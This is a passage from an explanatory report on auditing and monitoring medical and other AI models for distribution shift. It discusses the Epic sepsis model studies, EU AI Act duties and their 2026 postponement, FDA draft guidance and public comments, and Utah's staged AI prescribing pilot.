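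Real records have too many features for a table like this. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs. With equal numbers of each, a case's weight is the classifier's estimated probability that it belongs to the other group. An intensive-care patient is certainly new, so that patient's weight is zero.

Each term points to a different remedy. If the first term is large, the provider may be able to reweight the old training data. A large middle term may call for new correct answers or an additional input, and a large third term may call for data on the new kinds of case. Cai and colleagues applied the method to models that predict employment from census data. One model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, and they attributed much of the gap to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment.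 They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. When they added it, a model trained only on West Virginians reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

An auditor could easily misread the middle term, as that result shows. The term measures a change in the relation between the *recorded* inputs and the outcome, so a shift in something nobody recorded looks the same as a real concept shift. In the census tests, the researchers knew the cause because they had created the problem. Cai and colleagues also warn that the split between the first and third terms is somewhat arbitrary, so in the hospital example it is safer to report eight points from changed inputs and five from a changed relation. Even these figures are uncertain, because nobody knows what the error in intensive care would have been a year earlier. The formula works for error rates and Brier scores but not directly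 for AUROC, which compares pairs of patients rather than averaging over individual cases.

The decomposition narrows the search, but people still have to find the cause. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist covers changes in technology, population and setting, and behaviour. A hospital might have switched to a new system of diagnosis codes or taken over rural practices, or higher payments for sepsis might have led doctors to record it more often. A suspected cause is more convincing if the errors began when the change took effect and only in the wards it affected. The audit report should state how strong the evidence for the cause is when it recommends a remedy.

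### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, they compared the model's scores, produced every 15 minutes, with whether the patient developed sepsis.

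The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, though Youssef and colleagues put the lower end at 0.73. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group that an alert could most plausibly have helped.

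The two tests measured different things, so the gap can't be attributed to distribution shift alone. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the university that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was over the definition and timing of sepsis. An audit could separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the shift by applying both definitions to the same Michigan records. Any gap from Epic's figures that remained under Epic's definition would come from the change of hospital, patients and period.

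Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could only increase the share of missed cases, which was already 67%. It also wouldn't change the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

The same hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a feverish patient was now much more likely to have a virus. They also mention a change in the patients' demographics, so both kinds of shift may have contributed.

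A study of 24 hospitals found the same surge elsewhere. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, so alerts per patient more than doubled. But hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the patients who remained were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Alert counts can't show whether they were, so an auditor would compare patients with the same score before and after March 2020 and check whether a smaller share of the later group had sepsis. The committee was right not to wait for that analysis. Still, the 2018–19 records show that the model was already performing poorly, and a routine audit of its first year could have revealed this before the pandemic.

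### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The main changes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, are that hospitals train the model on their own data and that it predicts sepsis by an international clinical definition. The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's between 0.65 and 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

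These are real improvements, but they vary by site. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from one site to the other would perform very differently. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts hospital stays or individual predictions. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.90 at Emory and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. With every prediction counted separately, Emory's fell to 0.76 and Oregon's to 0.79, which reverses their order. An audit that switched from counting stays to counting predictions could therefore report a decline when performance had not changed.

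Two features of the test may make the new version look better than it is. The test followed Epic's recommendation to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also relies on orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals installed the new version, so this effect is probably small.

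All four health systems, including Michigan, used the old version for live alerts until they replaced it, so the 2020 shutdown was not permanent. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. External studies of the old version have reported AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Because that range is so wide, a hospital still using the old version can't infer from studies done elsewhere how well the model performs on its own patients.

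### Requirements for an audit framework

These studies did not follow a common procedure. The 44 requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues published in October 2026 could form the basis of one. The list draws on a search of 2,890 records and has 16 categories, from access for auditors to logging. Practitioners rated 43 requirements, and at least three-quarters of them agreed with each of 41. About 81% of their 5,504 ratings were favourable. Compatibility with existing infrastructure had the most support, at 88%, and prioritising the stakeholders most exposed to failures had the least, at 72%.

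The researchers added the 44th requirement because two respondents pointed out that systems depend on outside models, data, software and cloud services that an auditor may be unable to inspect. It requires an audit to identify these components, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion. The respondents never rated it because it came after the survey. It seems well worth keeping because a sepsis model can fail when a supplier changes a laboratory test or a data feed.

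The survey is weaker evidence than its totals suggest. Only 8% of the people invited replied, 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. The ratings show that people in the field find the list sensible, but few respondents had the long experience needed to judge which items an audit can omit.

### Who audits, and with what access

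The provider knows the model best but has an interest in the result. The hospital has the outcomes, and the Michigan study shows that it can audit a proprietary model without seeing inside it. Outsiders with access to neither the model nor the outcomes have to work with substitutes. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues worked with the news site STAT to train imitations of commercial sepsis models on a public dataset. The AUROC of one that used Epic's input features fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. This drop is a good reason to audit Epic's model, but it doesn't measure how that model performed.

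It would be sensible for the hospital to preserve the records, an independent auditor to run the analysis, and the provider to help explain the causes. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which allows an auditor to query the system, from white-box access to its internal parameters and "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and internal tests. A shift audit rarely needs the parameters, but it does need a runnable archived copy of each version, so that the auditor can feed in the logged inputs and confirm that the outputs match the log. Legal duties to keep logs will help only if the logs are complete enough for this check.

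Privacy need not prevent an audit across health systems. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues analysed each system's data separately and shared no patient records. The decomposition is harder to run this way, because the classifier needs old and new inputs in one place. A hospital can avoid this problem by using data from its own first months as the reference, but the audit then can't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

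### Changing the system after the audit

A provider could also pass an audit and then change the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study an auditor who can only send cases to a model and see its answers. The auditor wants to estimate some property, μ, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. After the audit, the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers on the cases the auditor sent. An audit is manipulation-proof, to within a margin ε, if no such switch can make the estimate wrong by more than ε:

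max |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε, over every possible model h that agrees with the audited one on the auditor's cases.

Here μ̂ is the auditor's estimate. Random sampling can fail this test badly. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group B, and group A consists of 200 equally common types of applicant. The auditor tries 100 of these types at random, finds 60 approvals and reports no gap. The lender can then refuse the other 100 types without changing any answer the auditor recorded, which lowers group A's approval rate to 30%.

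The solution is to choose cases whose answers limit how much the company can change the model's other answers. If the auditor knows that the model is a simple linear score, a modest number of well-chosen cases can come close to determining all its answers. If the model could give any combination of answers, the auditor in the example would have to try 180 of the 200 types to guarantee an error of at most five points. Yan and Zhang found that the best deterministic strategy took too much computation, so they designed a practical randomised one, but the auditor still has to know what family of models the company uses. Their analysis covers differences in approval rates, which depend only on the model's answers. To measure accuracy, the auditor would also need the correct answers.

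With large neural networks, making a switch detectable is probably more practical. The auditor can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, and the hospital's log can record the fingerprint of the version in use. If the two stop matching, the audit's conclusion lapses until someone has assessed the new version. This is harder for language models that a provider runs on its own servers and can change without notice. Unless the provider alone controls the logs, a retrospective audit has one advantage over a test, which is that it examines decisions about real people, so the provider can't prepare the system specially for it.

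### How often to audit

Several practitioners who commented on the 44 requirements warned against a full reassessment after every minor change and against overburdening low-risk systems. Small samples also limit how often audits are useful. The Michigan infection model covered 26,864 hospital stays in its live year but only 188 infections, or about 16 a month, so the results of a monthly audit would mostly reflect chance variation. A hospital that labels 20 cases a week needs about eight months of labels to detect a three-point fall in accuracy.

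An annual audit is a reasonable default for a high-risk system, with a longer interval where outcomes are rare or slow to arrive. A new model version, a new record system, a new type of patient, or an unexplained alarm should bring the audit forward. A hospital that replaces its record system in March should compare the old and new data feeds that month, which it can do without outcome data, and recompute performance as soon as enough patients' outcomes are known.

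## What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that support all four instruments, but it lets providers set nearly all the numbers. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, grading students and triaging emergency patients. Others are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes.

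### Tests and data before release

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Because the thresholds are set in advance, the provider can't pick a pass mark after seeing the results. A guarantee of 80% accuracy in each of three groups, confirmed at 95% confidence, would fit this wording well. So would a threshold of 90% average accuracy, which a system can pass with only 60% accuracy in a small group. A regulator could object that such a threshold doesn't suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no figure to support the objection.

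Article 10 is the closest the Act comes to requiring multi-domain testing. Training and testing data must be sufficiently representative. Under Article 10(4), they must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), authorities must presume that a system meets the Article 10(4) requirement if its provider trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting. A startup that uses samples from university students to develop a blood test for older men should fail these requirements.

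However, they don't require the provider to exclude any site's data from training. A provider could pool slides from five hospitals, split them at random into training and test sets, and still benefit from the presumption. The presumption also has no expiry, so it isn't clear whether it still applies when a hospital's patients change. It covers only Article 10(4), so the provider must still meet the duties in Article 15.

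### What the provider must declare

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both throughout the system's lifecycle. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring distributional robustness, since a system isn't performing consistently if its performance drops sharply when the patients change. The article's more detailed rule on robustness is narrower. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. A broken sensor or an empty field in a patient record clearly counts. An influx of older patients is harder to include because it isn't an error or a fault.

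The provider has to tell customers more about accuracy than about robustness. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13(3) also requires them to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, but its mention of metrics seems to apply only to accuracy. A provider might therefore describe robustness in a sentence or two without giving a number.

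The instructions must also list known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect these levels. This is probably the most useful line in the Act for addressing distribution shift. A provider could use it to state the uncertainty set by naming the sites, scanners and patient groups for which its figures hold.

The instructions must include results for particular groups only "when appropriate". But the technical documentation, which authorities can inspect, must give the accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. A regulator might therefore learn that accuracy is 60% in one group while the hospital sees only an average of 92.2%.

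### Logs and monitoring in use

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including those relevant to monitoring. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match. For a sepsis score or a hiring tool, the provider largely decides what to log, and the article doesn't expressly require the log to include correct answers. An auditor checking the sepsis score may have to get those from the hospital's records.

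Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is too short where outcomes arrive slowly. For example, at 20 labelled cases a week, a hospital needs about eight months to detect a three-point fall in accuracy. By the time of an annual audit, half the year's logs could be gone. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

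Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so the instructions largely determine how good the monitoring is. The hospital must take appropriate measures to collect 168 labelled cases a week if the instructions require them, but occasionally checking a dashboard may be enough if staff are only told to look out for anomalies. A provider that competes for customers has a reason to keep these requirements light.

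Article 72 makes the provider mainly responsible for monitoring. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan. But deployers are only a possible source of data under this article, and Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". A provider that needs patients' outcomes from a hospital will probably need a contract to get them.

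None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy, prescribes a worst-group metric or requires a retrospective audit at regular intervals.

| Articles | Instrument they support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 13 and 15 | Robustness metrics | The metric, the groups and the required level |
| 10(4) and 42(1) | Multi-domain tests | Whether to hold any site out of training |
| 26(5) and 72 | Continuous monitoring | The smallest fall to detect, the false-alarm rate and the delay |
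| 12 and 19 | Monitoring and shift audits | Whether to record outcomes, and who examines the logs |

An authority could carry out a shift audit itself. The Act gives it access to the provider's documentation and datasets where it needs them and, on a reasoned request, to logs under the provider's control. The provider must also investigate after a serious incident, such as a death. But a slow decline in accuracy may never produce an event that anyone recognises as a serious incident, so these powers could easily go unused in the cases where an audit would help most.

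### The AI Omnibus

The amendment known as the AI Omnibus postpones most of these duties. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists delays in European standards and guidance among the reasons for the postponement.

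| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies in general, but not its main high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules on overlaps with product law |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
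| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems for public authorities must comply |

The Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equivalent protection. Until it does, a medical device maker can't be sure which of these duties will apply in full.

The Omnibus also weakens the rules on monitoring plans. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of elements that every plan must include. The amended article requires only guidance, which must still include a template, by 2 September 2027. If the Commission takes until then, providers of hiring and credit systems will have three months to adapt their plans.

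Article 72 formally applies already, because the Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. It probably has no practical effect yet, because it covers high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1. The monitoring it requires is also meant to check compliance with Section 2, which contains the duty to write the technical documentation that holds the monitoring plan. As far as the AI Act is concerned, a provider that starts monitoring now does so voluntarily, although a medical device maker may already have monitoring duties under device law.

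A more lasting gap affects systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start. Except for systems intended for public authorities, Article 111 brings these under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. Distribution shift changes the data but not the design, so a private employer's hiring tool released in November 2027 could become less accurate for years as jobs and applicants change, and its provider would have no duty under Article 72 to find out. Redesigning the tool to correct the problem could bring it under the Act, which discourages the provider from doing so.

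### Standards that could supply the details

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into requirements that a provider can test. The European standards bodies draft them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Each standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to those requirements, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. International standards already exist, including a series on the robustness of neural networks, but following them doesn't in itself create this presumption.

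The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects. It lists accuracy and robustness separately and includes post-market monitoring under quality management. The deadline was 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after the decision, and most of the work was not finished by then. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, adopted an exceptional shortcut. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish the standard without a formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The first version may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

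The draft standard on robustness no longer has its original number and has no published timetable. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, describes a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, on which work began in May 2025. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. By July, the number prEN 18229-2 belonged to a draft on transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed no part on accuracy or robustness among the major standards.

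Two new projects began on 4 August 2026, one for accuracy (now DIN's Part 4) and one for robustness (now DIN's Part 5, with the planned number DIN EN 18229-5). Neither project page gives a draft or publication date. Another DIN page still has "Accuracy and robustness" as the title of Part 2, above a summary of the transparency standard, so the change is easy to miss.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the robustness project began, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request. Portail Qualité already lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published.

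If the standards bodies miss their deadline for the robustness standard and the Commission expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period, Article 41 allows it to write common specifications, which create the same presumption. Without a standard, providers of biometric systems must go to an outside assessment body, which can run its own tests. Providers of systems for hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses assess their own systems either way, so without a standard they would choose their own thresholds and check their own results.

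Even a finished standard may contain few numerical thresholds. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should instead require providers to choose and justify suitable ones. The brief takes a similar view of robustness. The draft accuracy standard fits this approach, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector.

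*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises this general approach. It argues that a robustness claim depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which changes the system must withstand and where people will use it. It also argues that the planned standards don't yet go into this detail, and proposes several layers of standards that take context into account.

That criticism is persuasive, but a general standard could still be useful. Although no single threshold could suit both an insulin pump and a hiring tool, a standard could require every provider to name the changes its claim covers, report accuracy in the worst group and state the smallest fall in accuracy its monitoring can detect. Regulators could then compare providers' choices, even if each provider set its own threshold.

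### The Spanish guide to monitoring plans

While providers wait for the Commission's guidance, they can use a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). AESIA developed it during a pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA intends to update it for the Omnibus. AESIA's companion guide on robustness also needs an update, because it cites prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard on accuracy and robustness.

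The monitoring guide recommends a system with four parts, which collect indicators, store them, send alerts and let supervisors examine the data. The plan should list every monitoring task with its purpose, frequency, the person responsible and the method for recording the result. It should also include a draft incident report and a staff training schedule. AESIA would welcome an independent assessment where possible but doesn't treat it as essential.

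A measurement becomes an indicator once the provider sets an acceptable range for it and explains what a value outside that range would mean. The guide gives examples.

| Indicator | Example reading | Example of an acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 85% to 100% |
| Error rate | 3% | 0% to 10% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Average length of text inputs | 6.8 tokens | 1 to 100 tokens |

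These are illustrations, and a provider shouldn't copy them. The first two contradict each other, because a system with 12% errors has 88% accuracy, which passes one check and fails the other. The range for text length is so wide that inputs could become more than ten times as long without an alert. The tables have no indicator for accuracy by group, and the guide doesn't ask the provider to state a false-alarm rate or how long its monitor will take to detect a given fall. A provider could follow the guide closely and still have a monitor that almost never detects a moderate decline.

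The advice on periodic checks is better. AESIA recognises that correct answers often arrive too late for continuous monitoring, so it also recommends regular manual evaluations. It advises providers to keep a history of the results so that they notice a decline before accuracy falls below the minimum. In the guide's example, three successive tests give 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2%, all above a minimum of 98%. But the provider also needs to know how many cases each test covered. With 1,000 cases per test, those figures mean two, four and eight errors, and chance could explain the rise.

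AESIA also warns that metrics can improve for the wrong reasons. If a system favours certain employees for promotion and the provider retrains it on the resulting promotions, its confidence in favouring them will appear to grow. The guide recommends a control sample, in which human resources staff assess some employees without the system and the provider compares their decisions with the system's. This produces evidence about people the system would have rejected. But agreement doesn't prove that the system is right, because the staff may share the bias that it learned from their earlier decisions. The employer would also need to follow the promoted employees' later performance, which could take years.

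## What American regulators ask of medical devices and bank models

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so a provider's duties depend on what its system is for. Federal regulators have written detailed advice on distribution shift for medical devices and bank models, but very little of it is binding.

### Test data and subgroups in the FDA's draft guidance

Companies normally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI medical device. More than 96% of AI devices get it through a procedure called 510(k), according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In a 510(k) application, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest devices need premarket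 approval. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers what companies should include in all three kinds of application.

The draft goes further than the AI Act on test data. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that the company keep them away from the model's developers. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. A company that tests on foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The FDA is worried that a model may learn shortcuts, such as recognising the ruler in photographs of melanomas, which a test would miss if its photographs contained the same rulers.

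Three sites are still very few. A device that worked adequately at only 37% of American hospitals would pass at three randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A company is also unlikely to choose its sites at random.

The FDA also recommends a plan for analysing subgroups, which should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A company that follows this advice will report results by domain as well as by patient group. If it makes a specific claim about a group, it should test enough members to support the claim. Otherwise the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" in each group. With 50 cases, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a device could easily appear acceptable for a group in which it performs poorly.

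Where the risk justifies it, the company should also test how well the model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use. The draft doesn't specify a metric for this or limit how far performance may fall. Its advice on test procedure is firmer. The company should set its criteria for success in advance, correct for testing several hypotheses at once, and report any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells. These steps make it harder to adjust the model after seeing the test results.

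All of this is advice, since "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The draft probably carries more weight than that implies, because the FDA also decides whether the company's evidence is good enough.

### When the FDA can require monitoring

In the draft, the FDA accepts that tests before release may not control every risk, because patients, diseases and data change, and that users may not notice a decline in performance, for example when one clinician sees the prediction and another sees what happens to the patient. It therefore recommends a monitoring plan that covers changes in performance and their possible causes, including shifts in patients, disease frequency, inputs and how people use the device. The plan should also cover faults such as missing values and duplicate records, and explain how the company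 will correct problems and inform users. The company may seek a predetermined change control plan, which allows listed changes without a new application.

Whether the company must have a monitoring plan depends on its route to market.

| Route | When a monitoring plan is compulsory |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | Generally only if it is already a special control for that type of device |
| De Novo | If the FDA makes it a special control for the new type of device |
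| Premarket approval | If the FDA makes it a condition of approval |

A special control is a binding requirement for one type of device. It also applies to later products of that type, so a single De Novo decision can set the rules for a whole product category. On 30 November 2026, the FDA codified special controls for two types of software, one that analyses images from capsule endoscopy and one that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026). It had classified both types in December 2023.

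Whatever route a device takes to market, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA and run a quality system with procedures for defective products and corrective action. But the FDA generally doesn't check the quality system when it reviews a 510(k) application. As with serious-incident reporting under the AI Act, a gradual decline in a model's performance may also never trigger a report, because each additional missed case looks like the ones the model missed before.

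These rules probably help explain why so few FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan in the review that Dolin and colleagues cite. Most companies use a route to market for which the FDA rarely requires one.

### The 2025 request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA issued a *Request For Public Comment* on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that companies evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict performance in changing conditions. The FDA asked which metrics people use, over what period, and how they weight them. It also asked how they detect changes in inputs and outputs, how they combine human review with automated monitoring, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA was most interested in methods already in wide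 clinical use, and it stressed that the request proposed no new policy.

More than 100 responses arrived, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, and they disagreed mainly about who should do the work.

Device makers want the FDA to rely on its existing rules. AdvaMed, their main trade group, argued that prescriptive new monitoring requirements could harm both safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that the quality rules already require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with defective products. A second system would duplicate work, but complaints are a poor way to detect drift, because a doctor who sees one wrong prediction cannot tell that the error rate has risen. The quality rules could accommodate statistical monitoring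 if the FDA specified what that monitoring had to detect.

The same association suggested that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after release. This is the industry's weakest argument, because all four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed were locked and still lost calibration.

Hospitals want monitoring but think vendors should be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association asked for standards, scaled to the device's risk, that include performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It noted that some rural hospitals lack the staff for continuous measurement. It also proposed adding a field to the FDA's incident reports for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. The field would help investigators, but it can be filled in only if someone has already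 compared the two populations.

The association's most promising idea is to let a company that submits a detailed monitoring plan get several uses of a device cleared with fewer applications. This would give companies a commercial reason to monitor, which the current rules mostly don't. The FDA would have to check that the company carried out the plan, or the arrangement would reduce scrutiny before release without adding any afterwards.

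The hospitals also want the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards won't apply to decision-support tools that fall outside the legal definition of a device because clinicians independently review their recommendations. This review can catch a bad recommendation for one patient, but it is much less likely to reveal a slow change across thousands. Federal requirements for some of these tools are also getting weaker. An October 2026 rule on certified health-record software removes the risk-management requirements for predictive decision support and the duty to provide information about the tools' sources, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

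Patients who responded asked for more openness and for measures of harm that incident reports rarely include, such as extra appointments, delays and distress. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) similarly asked for metrics beyond accuracy, according to its newsletter *Washington Download* (2025). AMIA also wants institutions to share data for joint reports.

For fiscal 2026, the FDA planned to finalise the 2025 draft guidance if resources allowed, as MedTech Dive reported. On 1 October 2026 it made the guidance a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The agency is working on generative AI separately and has sought views on how to monitor such devices after release (FDA, 2026). Even if finalised, the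 2025 draft would still be guidance and wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to monitor a device.

### Utah's staged pilot

Utah has tried another approach, in which doctors check less of an AI system's work as it treats more patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its AI prescribes acne treatments without the patient seeing a doctor. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the AI chooses among eight creams and gels. A 2024 state law allows Utah's AI office and its licensing division to suspend enforcement of certain rules for such trials (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

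*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review, which HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes in detail. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Some coverage describes this last check as weekly, which would shorten delays but wouldn't change the number of checks needed to detect a problem.

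Suppose a share p of the prescriptions are errors that a reviewing doctor would reject. The chance of finding at least one error in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches 95% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. The table assumes one prescription per patient and, in the last stage, 500 prescriptions a month.

| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Error rate with a 95% chance of producing at least one finding | When an error comes to light |
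|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | Before the patient gets the prescription |
| Next 400 patients | 400 | 0.75% | Up to about a week later |
| All later patients | 50 a month | 5.8% in any one month | Up to about a month later |

If the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. That may well be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be hard to accept for a drug that can cause serious harm.

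Small groups get much less protection. If one patient in ten has a skin type that the AI handles badly, the first stage includes only about ten of them. The error rate in that group would have to be 26% for the physicians to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake. In the second stage, with 40 such patients, it would have to be about 7%.

The calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, the error rates in the table roughly double. Nolla has to report how often its AI and the physicians agree, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. But a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it. A control sample like the one AESIA recommends, in which physicians choose without seeing the AI's answer, would avoid this.

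A more basic weakness is that physicians check most intensively at the start, while drift develops later. Suppose the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% in the last stage, perhaps because the app now attracts different patients. Physicians would need to check about 390 prescriptions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with one test at the 5% level. At a 10% sampling rate, the AI will have issued about 3,900 prescriptions by then, with about 78 more errors than at the old rate, whatever its monthly volume. At 500 prescriptions a month, this takes almost eight months of a one-year pilot.

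The second stage would be more useful if the state tied the next step to results as well as to the number of patients. For example, it could reduce oversight only if the physicians find at most three errors in the 400 prescriptions. A system with a true error rate of 2% would pass that test only about 4% of the time. Utah does require written approval before two other healthcare pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic-floor therapy, can reduce human oversight.

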